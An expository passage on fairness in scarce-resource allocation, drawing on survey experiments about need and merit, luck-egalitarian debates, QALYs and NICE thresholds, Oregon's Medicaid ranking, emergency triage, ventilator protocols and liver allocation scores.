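Miller reports that a large sample of Europeans rated guaranteeing basic needs above both reducing large income gaps and recognising merit (Forsé and Parodi, 2009). In James Konow's survey work from 2001, respondents tended to favour outcomes that met everyone's needs, but would accept meeting needs less fully for a large gain in efficiency. When Eviathar Matania and Ilan Yaniv (2007) had people allocate teaching resources, participants moved towards making sure that every student had what they required in a basic subject such as mathematics, but cared more about the overall result in an optional one such as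 theatre.

John Scott and Brian Bornstein (2009) described the same goods to participants in two scenarios, ordinary times and the aftermath of a flood. Participants gave need more weight in the flood scenario, which makes sense if people respond to urgency. The participants also wanted to reward contributors with extra medicine.

None of these studies measures how much of a resource people would divert from a need to a want. Bauer, Romann and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Winter is coming*. They asked 100 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how badly four villagers needed firewood. The average rating was 6.8 for avoiding a life-threatening illness, 6.0 for not feeling cold, 4.1 for joining in village social life, and 3.3 for heating an art studio, which is a want by most of the tests for needs.

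Another 200 people divided 1,000 logs between two villagers, knowing that this was only about enough for one. When both had chopped equal amounts, the villager whose life was at risk received about 765 logs and the artist about 235. The artist would have received nothing under strict priority. Across all the pairings of different needs, participants gave the whole pile to the person with the more basic need in only 80 of 2,400 decisions.

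This is good evidence that people don't treat needs as absolute, though it probably overstates their generosity to artists. The researchers told participants that nobody knew how cold the winter would be, so a smaller pile made illness more likely but not certain. People might divide the wood differently if the 235 logs were the difference between life and death. Many people also dislike giving anyone nothing.

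Merit also mattered less when people were in need. When one villager had chopped 200 logs and the other 800, and both needed wood to survive, participants gave the one who had chopped less only slightly less wood. The gap was wider when both wanted the wood to heat a studio. This fits the idea that people are willing to divide comforts according to effort but are reluctant to do the same with what someone needs to stay healthy.

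Weiss and colleagues asked 116 people, mostly students, to imagine that only the state can provide housing, and told about half of them that a household needs 1,000 units of space for a decent life. Participants rated how just it would be to give every household nothing, 200 units, 400 units and so on up to 2,000. Among those told about the 1,000 units, over 95% gave the lowest possible rating to providing nothing. Their average rating was about 27% at 800 units, jumped to about 70% at 1,000, and rose more slowly after that. So people saw some value in space beyond what a household needs, but much less than in reaching the threshold.

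*Needs and justice*, a University of Oldenburg interview with Bauer about the housing research, adds that ratings rose roughly in proportion to space in a control group that was not told about the 1,000 units. Telling people where the threshold is seems to create the jump. Bauer also says that the average hides quite different individual ideas of justice.

An allocator that learns from public ratings would move households from 800 units to 1,000 before it moved anyone from nothing to 200, because the first few hundred units barely raised the score. Weiss and colleagues warn that the very poorest may get too little attention for this reason.

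### Expensive tastes

Many philosophers think the allocator should consider how people came to have their needs and wants, as well as what those needs and wants are. Luck egalitarians hold that nobody should be worse off than others through bad luck, but that people should bear the consequences of their own choices. On this view, people deserve compensation for needs they were born with, but may not deserve it for needs they brought on themselves.

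In 1981 Dworkin imagined a man called Louis, who sets out to acquire refined tastes and ends up needing plovers' eggs and vintage claret to be as happy as everyone else. An allocator that aimed at equal satisfaction would have to give Louis more than his neighbours. Dworkin thought this unfair to them, because Louis had an equal share to begin with and should choose his pleasures with its size in mind. He made an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, which he compared to handicaps.

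G. A. Cohen answered in 1989 that Dworkin had drawn the line in the wrong place. In his example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, while Paul hates fishing and loves photography, which is expensive. Cohen argued that if Paul didn't choose his taste and can't get rid of it, he is unlucky in the same way as someone with weak legs. Louis can't claim the same bad luck, because he chose his taste.

If Cohen is right, E might have a claim to extra electricity, provided that E never chose to love hot tubs and can't enjoy an evening that uses less power. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's results suggest that few people would agree. The Smith who valued fruit at only $0.20 a pound needed far more of it than Jones to get equal enjoyment. Just 6% of respondents gave him that larger share, although nothing in the question suggested that he had chosen his tastes. Prices are an imperfect measure of enjoyment, so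 this doesn't refute Cohen. But an allocator would also have to find out whether E could learn to like card games, and E could get more electricity by saying no.

### Needs that people bring on themselves

Suppose A's lungs are failing because A smoked for forty years against a doctor's advice. A strict luck egalitarian would rank A's need for oxygen below that of a patient with a congenital disease, and might not even rank it above E's hot tub.

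Elizabeth Anderson attacked this implication in 1999. She argued that if an uninsured driver carelessly caused a crash, luck egalitarians would have to leave the driver to die at the roadside. She also objected to how they treat the people they do help, because the state has to pry into those people's lives and then, in effect, certify them as inferior. She would instead guarantee everyone the capabilities they need to stand as equals among fellow citizens, for life and regardless of past mistakes. She would not compensate people for expensive tastes. Under her view, A would get the oxygen, and E would have no claim to extra power, however E came to love hot tubs.

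Luck egalitarians usually reply that compassion may require sending the driver an ambulance even when justice doesn't. They thereby accept Anderson's practical point that the ambulance should come, though they give a different reason for it.

Public opinion lies between the two. Bauer and Romann, in *Equal Deeds, Different Needs*, tested a case very close to A's. Two people had each chopped 500 logs, and one had a metabolic disease and needed a warmer room. All 400 participants judged two versions of the case, one in which the disease was congenital and one in which it came from heavy smoking against medical advice. They gave the smoker significantly less than the person born with the disease, but still more than half of the wood. Averaged over both versions, the needier person received about 58%. Dividing the wood in proportion to need would have averaged 70%, so participants gave less than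 a proportional share even when the person was not to blame for the disease.

According to Miller, Linda Skitka and Philip Tetlock (1992) found that when resources were scarce, people favoured those who weren't responsible for their need. When there was enough for everyone, only political conservatives still wanted to refuse people who were responsible for theirs. Miller also cites work by Lars Schwettmann (2012) on winter fuel as a case in which people favour those who didn't cause their own need. But an earlier experiment by Wulf Gaertner and Schwettmann (2007) found that responsibility made little difference, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the scenario researchers present.

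On the battery's first day there is enough oxygen for A whatever A did, so refusing it would only punish A. The decision is harder when the battery can run only one concentrator and two people with equally bad lungs apply, one of whom smoked. Using their pasts to break the tie would match what many people think, but it would be hard to do fairly. The smoker may have started at fourteen and been addicted ever since, and Frankfurt's test counts an addict's need as one the person can't get rid of. Medical records show smoking mainly when patients have admitted to it, so the rule would penalize honest patients most, and others would soon learn not to disclose their smoking. A lottery between the two would avoid both problems.

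## Quality-adjusted life years in healthcare rationing

An allocator designed to minimise harm needs harm scores it can defend, and giving A's oxygen 100 points and C's insulin 30 is guesswork. Health services have the same problem because they must compare cancer drugs with hip operations and antidepressants. Many of them use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health, or a longer time in worse health that people judge equal to it. The term dates from the early 1970s, according to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, and in 1977 economists first proposed using it to weigh a treatment's benefits against its cost.

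### How a state of health gets a number

Each state of health gets a value on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. The values come from asking people to make unpleasant choices. The University of Sheffield's *Measuring and Valuing Health Useful Terminology* explains the two main methods, using frequent migraines as an example.

In the time trade-off, someone imagines living with migraines for ten years. The interviewer offers a shorter life in full health and varies its length until the person finds the two equally good. If that happens at eight years, migraines have a value of 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. The person can keep the migraines for certain or take a gamble that leads either to full health or to a worse outcome, usually death. If the two options seem equally good when the chance of full health is 0.8, the value is again 0.8.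 The two methods can give different values, since someone who dislikes risk might refuse the gamble until the chance of full health reached 0.95.

Interviewing every patient like this would be impractical, so researchers usually give patients a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, each of these areas has five levels, from no problems to extreme ones, giving 3,125 possible states. A scoring table called a value set converts each state into a number.

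Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) describe in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* how they and their colleagues made the British table. They interviewed 1,200 adults, used the time trade-off to value 102 of the states, and estimated the rest with a statistical model. A short summary of the study, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, gives the worst state a value of −0.567, which means roughly that people would give up nearly six years of healthy life to avoid ten years in that state.

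According to *Annexe 3* (2020), a review on the British government's website, multiplying years by these values matches people's preferences only under strong assumptions. People would have to regard an even chance of living 25 years or 1 year as no worse than 13 years for certain. They would also have to give up the same fraction of their remaining life to escape an illness, whether they had five years left or fifty. Experiments contradict both assumptions, so a QALY is a rough guide to what patients would choose, and small differences between totals aren't very reliable.

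### Two treatments and one budget

To find out how many QALYs a treatment adds, multiply the years spent in each state by that state's value, add up the results, and subtract the total the patient would have had without treatment. Here are two invented treatments competing for £900,000:

| | Cancer drug | Pain treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Without it | 1 year at 0.6 = 0.6 | 10 years at 0.6 = 6 |
| With it | 3 years at 0.7 = 2.1 | 10 years at 0.7 = 7 |
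| QALYs gained per patient | 1.5 | 1 |
| Cost per patient | £45,000 | £15,000 |
| Cost per QALY gained | £30,000 | £15,000 |
| Patients the budget can treat | 20 | 60 |
| Total QALYs gained | 30 | 60 |

The pain treatment wins easily, although nobody in that group was going to die. (The table ignores discounting. English appraisals normally count health for 3.5% less for each year it lies in the future.)

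The result also depends on the scoring table. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund. On 27 August 2026, it replaced a table from the 1990s with the one by Rowen and colleagues, according to Lamb (2026), writing for the drug industry's trade body in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

*How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), published by the health economics society ISPOR, summarises a study by Aline Navega Biz and colleagues, who applied the new table to 39 past NICE decisions. On average, cancer treatments gained 12.5% more QALYs than before, while treatments for other conditions that improve quality of life without prolonging it gained 37.5% fewer. If the two invented treatments changed by the same percentages, the cancer drug would cost about £26,700 per QALY and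 the pain treatment £24,000. Most of the difference between them would disappear, even though the treatments' effects on patients had not changed.

This is probably because the new table gives many states of ill health higher values, so a year lived with an illness counts for more and relieving the illness counts for less. *Technical Support Document 23* (Wailoo, 2024; updated September 2026) estimates that a typical group of 62-year-olds can expect 11.96 discounted QALYs by the old table and 12.69 by the new one.

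### From a ratio to a decision

NICE usually judges one new treatment at a time, so it compares the treatment's cost per QALY with a threshold. Since April 2026 the normal range has been £25,000 to £35,000, up from £20,000 to £30,000. Under NICE's manual, a committee will normally recommend a treatment below £25,000 if it believes the estimate. Between £25,000 and £35,000, the committee has to discuss how certain the estimate is, which benefits it leaves out, and how the treatment would affect health inequalities. Above £35,000, the case for the treatment has to get stronger as the cost rises. For very rare diseases, the threshold starts at £100,000 and can rise to £300,000 if the treatment adds a great deal of health.

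At £30,000 per QALY, the hypothetical cancer drug was at the top of the old range and is in the middle of the new one.

In theory the threshold should equal the cost per QALY of whatever care the NHS gives up to pay for the new treatment. NICE accepts this, but says it lacks the information to calculate the figure. In 2015 the economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that the NHS produced an extra QALY for about £13,000. Huseyin Naci and colleagues used £15,000 per QALY in *The Lancet* in 2024 to judge the new drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. Patients gained about 3.75 million QALYs from these drugs, at a cost of £75 billion. The researchers estimated that the same money would have produced 5 million QALYs if the NHS had spent it on existing services.

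The £15,000 figure is uncertain because it comes from comparing death rates in areas with different health budgets, then assuming that spending affects quality of life in a similar way. But the true figure would have to be about two-thirds higher to justify even the bottom of the new range. If £15,000 is about right, spending £45,000 to give one cancer patient 1.5 QALYs means that other patients lose about 3 QALYs.

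The government announced the 2026 increase as part of a deal that spared British drug exports from American tariffs, and new evidence about the NHS doesn't seem to have prompted it. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, welcomes a formal process for changing the threshold but asks whether any evidence supports the new numbers and whether higher spending on medicines will displace other care. The government's response to its consultation, *Changes to NICE regulations*, gives ministers a limited power to set the core threshold. That power is defensible because a threshold is partly a decision about how much to spend on health, but it lets trade policy affect which patients get treatment.

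NICE expects the change to add three to five medicines to the roughly 70 it recommends each year. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports an estimate by the drug industry's trade body of how many people would gain. The number who would lose is harder to estimate, because a patient who waits longer for a scan cannot know that a new drug used up the money. In one public dialogue about NICE's work, very few participants knew beforehand that paying for new treatments displaces other care. Learning this made many of them more cautious about giving severe conditions extra weight.

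### Adding a weight for severity

NICE counts all QALYs equally by default. It has made exceptions since 2009, when it began giving extra weight to drugs that prolonged the lives of people who would otherwise die soon. OHE reports that critics found the rule too narrow because it ignored improvements in quality of life, and that British surveys typically found no public support for such a premium. In 2022 NICE replaced it with a severity modifier, which works as follows:

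1. Estimate how many QALYs people of the same age and sex in the general population can expect over the rest of their lives.
2. Estimate how many the patients can expect with the care they get now.
3. Subtract the patients' figure from the general population's. The result is the absolute shortfall.
4. Divide the absolute shortfall by the general population's figure to get the proportional shortfall.
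5. Look up the weight for each shortfall and use the higher one.
6. Multiply the QALYs that the new treatment adds by this weight, and recalculate the cost per QALY.

| Weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 QALYs or more |

A shortfall exactly at a cut-off gets the higher weight. The next table applies the rule to three groups of patients. The first two come from Wailoo's examples, and the third is the group eligible for the cancer drug, assuming an average age of 62. All figures are discounted at 3.5% a year.

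| Patients | QALYs expected without the condition | QALYs expected with it | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20, half of full health until death at 70 | 24.9 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 0.53 | 1.2 |
| Aged 62, long-term illness | 12.69 | 6.03 | 6.66 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Aged 62, cancer | 12.69 | 0.6 | 12.09 | 0.95 | 1.7 |

The 20-year-olds and the 62-year-olds with a long-term illness lose almost the same share of their future health. Only the 20-year-olds get extra weight, because they have more years to lose. Without discounting, their absolute shortfall would be 35 QALYs and they would get the top weight.

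The cancer drug's 1.5 QALYs now count as 2.55, so its cost falls from £30,000 to about £17,600 per weighted QALY and it passes easily. But if patients could already expect 0.65 QALYs instead of 0.6, a difference of 18 days in full health, their proportional shortfall would drop just below 0.95 and their weight to 1.2. The drug would then cost about £25,900 per weighted QALY. Weights that fall gradually, like those Hassoun gives Maya and Leo, would avoid this jump.

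*NICE's new methods* objects that weights like these effectively raise the threshold for some treatments. A weight of 1.7 raises the normal range to £42,500 to £59,500 per ordinary QALY. NICE openly acknowledges that other patients may lose more health than the treated patients gain. If £25,000 spent elsewhere buys one QALY, each course of the cancer drug displaces 1.8 QALYs to gain 1.5. NICE may still recommend such a drug because it sees a moral case for valuing its patients' gains more highly.

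NICE set the cut-offs for the weights to keep the average weight per decision about the same as under the old end-of-life rule. This was a practical way to avoid increasing costs, but it doesn't show that a severely ill person's QALY is morally worth 1.7 of anyone else's.

Norway and the Netherlands have each relied on only one kind of shortfall. Norway uses the absolute shortfall, without discounting. In 2015 a Norwegian government working group proposed weights that rise from 1, for a loss of less than 4 QALYs, to 3, for a loss of 20 or more. Parliament accepted the principle but did not fix the weights. The Dutch use the proportional shortfall to set the most they will pay per QALY, which is €20,000 when patients lose between 10% and about 40% of their remaining health, €50,000 for losses up to about 70%, and €80,000 for greater losses.

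These rules rank the same patients differently. Under the Norwegian proposal, the 20-year-olds get a weight of 3 and the cancer patients, who lose about 18 undiscounted QALYs, get 2.6. The Dutch would pay up to €80,000 per QALY for the cancer patients and only €50,000 for the 20-year-olds. England also favours the cancer patients. None of the three countries is clearly mistaken. Someone who thinks dying at 62 is less bad than being ill from age 20 has reason to prefer absolute shortfall, while someone who thinks imminent death is equally bad at any age has reason to prefer proportional shortfall.

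### Oregon's tooth caps

Oregon tried to ration care almost directly by cost-effectiveness. In 1989 the state decided to cover more people under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, by paying for fewer treatments. A commission of five doctors, four members of the public, a nurse and a social worker ranked more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments. The state would fund treatments from the top of the list down until the money ran out.

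The commission's draft list of May 1990 embarrassed everyone. David Hadorn, a physician who analysed it the following year, compared some neighbouring entries:

| Treatment | Gain in quality of life | Years it lasts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | 0.08 | 4 | $38 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 |

The formula ranked capping a tooth one place above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, in which the pregnancy grows outside the womb and can kill the mother. Both treatments cost about $118 per QALY, because the $4,015 spent on one surgery would pay for about 105 tooth caps, which together add as many QALYs. Splints for jaw pain likewise ranked just above surgery for appendicitis. These rankings show the headache problem in a real budget, where many small benefits can add up to match the benefit of saving a life.

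Commentators disagreed about what had gone wrong. Hadorn blamed the method, because people feel a strong duty to rescue someone whose life is in danger, whatever the cost per QALY. David Eddy, another physician, blamed its execution, including crude estimates of cost and benefit. Eddy was probably right about many of the odd rankings, but perfect data would not have solved Hadorn's problem, because a formula that adds up small gains will count enough tooth caps as equal in value to saving a life.

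The commission started again, sorting treatments into 17 broad categories and ranking the categories using public meetings and its own judgement. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came at the top. It then ranked the treatments within each category and moved some by hand when the result looked wrong. Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) describes a later version, in use from 2008, with nine ranked categories and more emphasis on prevention and chronic disease. Ranking the categories first works rather like the several thresholds that would protect household D, since dentistry stays below life-saving surgery no matter how many teeth could be capped.

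Oregon still needed federal permission to run the plan. The federal government refused in 1992, arguing that the list might discriminate against disabled people because it relied on a survey in which the public had rated life with various disabilities. It approved the plan in 1993, after the state agreed to changes.

### The disability objection

The philosopher John Harris had made a similar argument in 1987. Suppose two people have the same fatal disease, and one of them uses a wheelchair, so the scoring table values each year of that person's life at 0.7 QALYs. A drug would give each of them ten more years. The wheelchair user gains 7 QALYs and the other person gains 10. If the drug costs £210,000, it costs £30,000 per QALY for the wheelchair user and £21,000 for the other. Harris called this double jeopardy, because someone already disabled by bad luck then has a weaker claim to the treatment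 that would keep them alive.

Defenders of QALYs reply that bodies like NICE judge a drug for everyone with the condition rather than scoring individuals, so both patients would get it or neither would. NICE also requires committees to follow equality law when they consider treating subgroups differently. This answers Harris's example, but it doesn't answer the objection for diseases that disable nearly everyone who has them, such as muscular dystrophy, because a drug that prolongs these patients' lives earns fewer QALYs for the whole group.

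Another reply is that refusing to score disability as a loss would also hurt disabled people. If using a wheelchair had a value of 1, an operation that restored someone's ability to walk would gain no QALYs, and the health service would have no reason to fund it. The economists and physicians who described this dilemma call it the QALY trap. Disabled people often have the most to gain from treatments that improve quality of life, so the 37.5% fall in such gains under the new British table should worry them.

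Peter Singer and colleagues argued in 1995 that people who didn't know whether they would be disabled would choose to maximise QALYs, because this would give them the best prospects overall. Perhaps they would, but they might well buy some insurance against losing priority for life-saving treatment, as Dworkin's buyers insure against bad luck.

There is also a dispute about whose values to use. They usually come from the public, most of whom are imagining disabilities they have never had. In a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, 54% of people with serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent, so the public may be undervaluing these lives. But people can adapt to conditions that still deserve treatment, as Sen's cheerful man did, so patients' own ratings also call for caution. Asking both groups and publishing the difference would at least show how much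 a decision depends on whose values are used.

A more direct solution is to stop discounting added years. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American body that assesses drug prices, reports the equal value of life years gained alongside the QALY. This measure assigns every added year a value of 0.851, an average for the American population, no matter who lives it. Harris's two patients would then gain 8.51 each. Improvements during years that patients would have lived anyway still count, so the measure avoids the QALY trap. The cancer drug would score 0.1 for the better first year and 1.7 for the two extra years, a total of 1.8 instead of 1.5. But a rival drug that gave patients the same two years in much better health would also score 1.8, because better health during added years does not raise the score.

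American law restricts QALYs without banning them. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people, to use a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover. When Medicare negotiates drug prices, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 bars it from using evidence that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable. A 2024 federal regulation forbids hospitals, state Medicaid programmes and other recipients of federal health funding to deny or limit care by using a measure that discounts added years of life because of disability. Researchers can still calculate QALYs, and the regulation appears to allow a measure that values added years equally. In February 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to remove QALYs from all federal health programmes, but the Senate did not take it up.

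### Borrowing the unit for other goods

An allocator of housing could use a similar unit. Its designers could ask people how many months in a secure home would be as good as ten months in a worse arrangement. Suppose the answers put the value of sleeping rough at 0.1, a hostel at 0.4, an overcrowded flat at 0.6 and a suitable flat at 0.95. A housing department can either pay for a year in a hostel for someone sleeping rough, or spend the same amount moving someone from the overcrowded flat to the suitable one. Over a year, the hostel place gains the equivalent of 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 months in a secure home, and the move to the suitable flat gains 12 × 0.35 = 4.2.

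The unit therefore favours the person who already has housing, because it measures only how much each person gains. The department has to add a weight to account for how badly off each person was to begin with. The person sleeping rough has a proportional shortfall of 0.9, which earns a weight of 1.2 on NICE's scale and raises the hostel's score to 4.32, enough to win. A weight of 1.1 would not have been enough. Someone has to choose the weight and justify it to the applicant who loses.

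Wailoo points out that NICE's definition of severity also covers health only from the moment a patient might receive the treatment. A housing department that copied it would treat a person who had slept rough for ten years the same as someone who had done so for a week, if their prospects were equal. The department could add past hardship to the shortfall if it had decent records.

The EQ-5D helps separate needs from wants because a treatment scores only if it prolongs life or improves one of the questionnaire's five dimensions, so most pleasures are not counted. Whoever designs a questionnaire for the five households must decide whether to include enjoyment. If it is included, E's hot tub gets a score, and many small scores like it can add up, as Oregon's tooth caps did. If it isn't, the hot tub scores only if E can show that it relieves pain.

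An allocator with a fixed stock and a complete list of requests has one advantage over NICE. It knows exactly what each award displaces, while NICE has to guess what the NHS will give up elsewhere. The allocator therefore needs no outside threshold. It can compare the benefit of giving B another kilowatt-hour with the benefit of granting the best refused request instead, and show both figures to the person who has to approve the decision.

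## Triage and organ allocation

A surgeon after a train crash has minutes to choose between particular people, whereas a committee that compares drugs by cost per QALY has months and decides for everyone with the same condition. Suppose two casualties will both die without surgery. The first has worse injuries and needs a six-hour operation that would give him a 5% chance of living. The second needs a one-hour operation with a 90% chance of success. Ranked by need alone, the first would be treated first. Triage combines urgency with expected benefit, so the surgeon starts with the second casualty, and may never reach the first if more people like the second are waiting.

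### Order in an emergency department

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that the physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel developed in the late 1990s. A nurse works through four questions:

1. Does the patient need a life-saving intervention now, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient goes to level 1.
2. Is it risky to wait, is the patient newly confused, or is the pain or distress severe? Any of these can justify level 2.
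3. How many kinds of resource, such as blood tests, scans or a drip, will the patient probably need? None means level 5, and one means level 4.
4. If the patient needs two or more, are the pulse, breathing rate or oxygen level in the danger zone? If so, the nurse considers level 2, and otherwise chooses level 3.

A suspected heart attack is usually level 2, a twisted ankle that needs an X-ray is level 4, and a repeat prescription is level 5. The third question measures work for the hospital more than harm to the patient, so someone who needs two tests goes ahead of someone who needs only a tablet, even if the second person is in somewhat more pain.

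The index places a patient whose heart has stopped at level 1, however slim the chance of survival, because an ordinary emergency department expects to treat everyone and only has to choose the order.

Dana Sax and colleagues (2023) compared the triage levels that nurses chose in 5.3 million visits to California emergency departments with the care patients later received. By this standard, about a third of the levels were wrong. Most of the errors gave patients too urgent a level. But nurses gave one of the top two levels to only 66% of the patients who turned out to need life-saving treatment.

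### Too few ventilators

In a pandemic a patient may need a ventilator for weeks, so a patient who arrives later may die waiting for one. In 2020 many American hospitals prepared for this with versions of a protocol by Douglas White and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh. It starts from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for the failure of each of six systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. Patients get 1 priority point for a SOFA score below 6, 2 for 6 to 8, 3 for 9 to 11, and 4 for 12 or more. The hospital adds 2 points for a disease that substantially shortens life, or 4 if the patient will probably die of it within a year. Patients with the fewest points have the highest priority.

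Here are three invented patients who all need a ventilator:

| SOFA score | Points for SOFA | Other illness | Points for illness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4 | None | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | Serious heart failure | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | None | 0 | 1 |

The least ill of the three patients gets the first ventilator. The other two are tied, so if a second ventilator becomes free, it goes to the one in the younger age group, or is assigned by lot if they are in the same group.

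Passing over the sickest patient makes sense only if the score predicts who will die. Robert Raschke and colleagues (2021) tested SOFA on 675 ventilated patients with COVID-19 pneumonia. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, SOFA ranked the patient who died as sicker 59% of the time. Ranking by age alone would have been right 66% of the time, and a coin toss 50%. SOFA predicts death better across a whole intensive-care unit, where patients differ more, but a hospital would have used the protocol to choose among patients like those in the study.

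The errors also differed by race. Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues (2021) studied about 113,000 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure and found that SOFA predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among white ones. Using it would have wrongly kept about 9% of the Black patients out of the highest priority group. Part of the problem was creatinine, a substance in the blood that SOFA uses to measure kidney failure. When the researchers left it out, the racial gap shrank.

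### Eight principles and one liver

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, whose objections to queues came up earlier, catalogued eight simple principles for allocating scarce treatment. The easiest way to see how they conflict is to give them a single liver and three invented patients:

| Patient | Age | Life expected without a transplant | Life expected with one | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 50 | 2 months | 6 years | 5.8 |
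| Paul | 66 | 6 months | 12 years | 11.5 |
| Mina | 25 | 3 years | 35 years | 32 |

Paul has waited longest.

| Aim | Principle | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people equally | Lottery | Anyone, with equal chances |
| | First come, first served | Paul |
| Favour the worst-off | Sickest first | Grace |
| | Youngest first | Mina |
| Maximise total benefit | Save the most lives | No preference, unless two people can share the liver |
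| | Most life-years | Mina |
| Promote or reward usefulness | Instrumental value | Someone whose work will save others, such as a nurse in an epidemic |
| | Reciprocity | Someone who has already given, such as a past organ donor |

Even principles with the same aim can favor different patients. Grace is worst off if we look at the patients' health today, and Mina is if we look at how much life each has had. Persad and colleagues reject sickest-first because it ignores prognosis and overlooks people who will be just as sick later, such as Mina, who will be in Grace's position in three years if livers stay scarce. Their "complete lives system" combines youngest-first, life-years, lives saved and lotteries, and adds instrumental value only in public health emergencies. It gives the highest priority to people from about 15 to 40, so Mina would come before Grace.

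The objection that Mina can wait depends on nobody like Grace joining the list next year, and somebody probably will. If nobody does, Grace can get this liver and Mina can get one next year, and both may live.

Britain has moved towards youngest-first allocation of donor hearts. Adults used to have priority over children for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and urgently ill children waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults. On 2 December 2026 the transplant authority announced that suitable adult hearts would go to urgently ill children first from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The authority expects the change to increase child heart transplants by a third.

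Miller cites a survey by Umgelter and colleagues (2015) in which health professionals gave more weight than the public to long-term survival and less to urgency. People without medical training split fairly evenly on whether scarce organs should go to urgent patients whose prospects are uncertain. An allocator that takes its weights only from clinicians will therefore pass over the sickest more often than many people would like.

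### Putting the sickest first by formula

Organ transplantation is the longest-running case of allocation by formula. American kidney allocation has used points since 1987. For livers, the United States adopted the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) in 2002:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

The INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and bilirubin and creatinine are measured in milligrams per decilitre. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.2 scores about 17. A higher score means a greater risk of dying within three months, so the formula ranks the sickest patients first. Since 2023 the American version has added 1.33 points for women, because their creatinine levels tend to make them look less ill than they are.

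Most countries have relied on MELD or a similar system, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. A drawback of ranking patients by how sick they are is that some are too ill to benefit much from a transplant. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* warns of futile operations unless the rules limit how sick a recipient can be.

### Britain's transplant benefit score

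Britain tried to include prognosis as well. A simulation compared allocation by need, by expected survival after the transplant, and by the difference the transplant makes. The last of these reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*. Since March 2018 a transplant benefit score has ranked most adults waiting for livers from donors who died of brain injury. (Livers from donors whose hearts stopped go to a nearby hospital, and doctors there choose the patient.)

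NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the procedure, which in simplified form runs like this:

1. The most urgent patients, such as those whose livers have suddenly failed, get the first offers, followed by several other special groups. If a liver is suitable for splitting and a child can use the smaller part, surgeons must split it, even if an adult wants it whole.
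2. A program picks one of two lists at random. With a probability of 90%, the offer goes to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. Otherwise it goes to patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, in order of waiting time.
3. On the main list, the program leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg.
4. For each remaining patient, it predicts survival without a transplant and survival with this particular liver. It uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests, kidney support and the size of any tumour, and six about the donor and the match.
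5. It subtracts the first prediction from the second. The patient with the largest difference gets the offer, and the hospital has 45 minutes to answer.

The predictions cover only five years because the designers lacked longer records. This limit greatly changes the ranking. If nobody can score more than five years, Grace scores 4.8, Paul 4.5 and Mina 2, which puts Mina last even though she stands to gain by far the most.

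The three are now in the same order as under sickest-first. When everyone would outlive the five years with a transplant, the prediction with a transplant is the same for all of them, so only the prediction without one affects their ranking. Real patients come fairly close to this. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025* gives five-year survival as 83% for adults after a first non-emergency transplant.

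### The case of the younger patients

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, complains that the five-year limit understates the benefit to younger people. It quotes a 2024 study by Attia and colleagues, who modelled the score for 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. These are their median results, in days:

| Prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
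|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the standard British measure of liver disease, and the American and European formulas did not favour either group. Almost all the difference in benefit comes from the prediction that older patients would die sooner without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer even when they were too well to qualify for the waiting list, while many younger patients had to become dangerously ill before they scored that high.

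If that prediction is right, the older patients are in greater need, and someone who believes in sickest-first allocation has little reason to object. But the prediction is hard to check, because waiting-list records can't show how long a person who received a liver would have lived without it. Attia and colleagues also warn that biases in these records may make the predictions less accurate.

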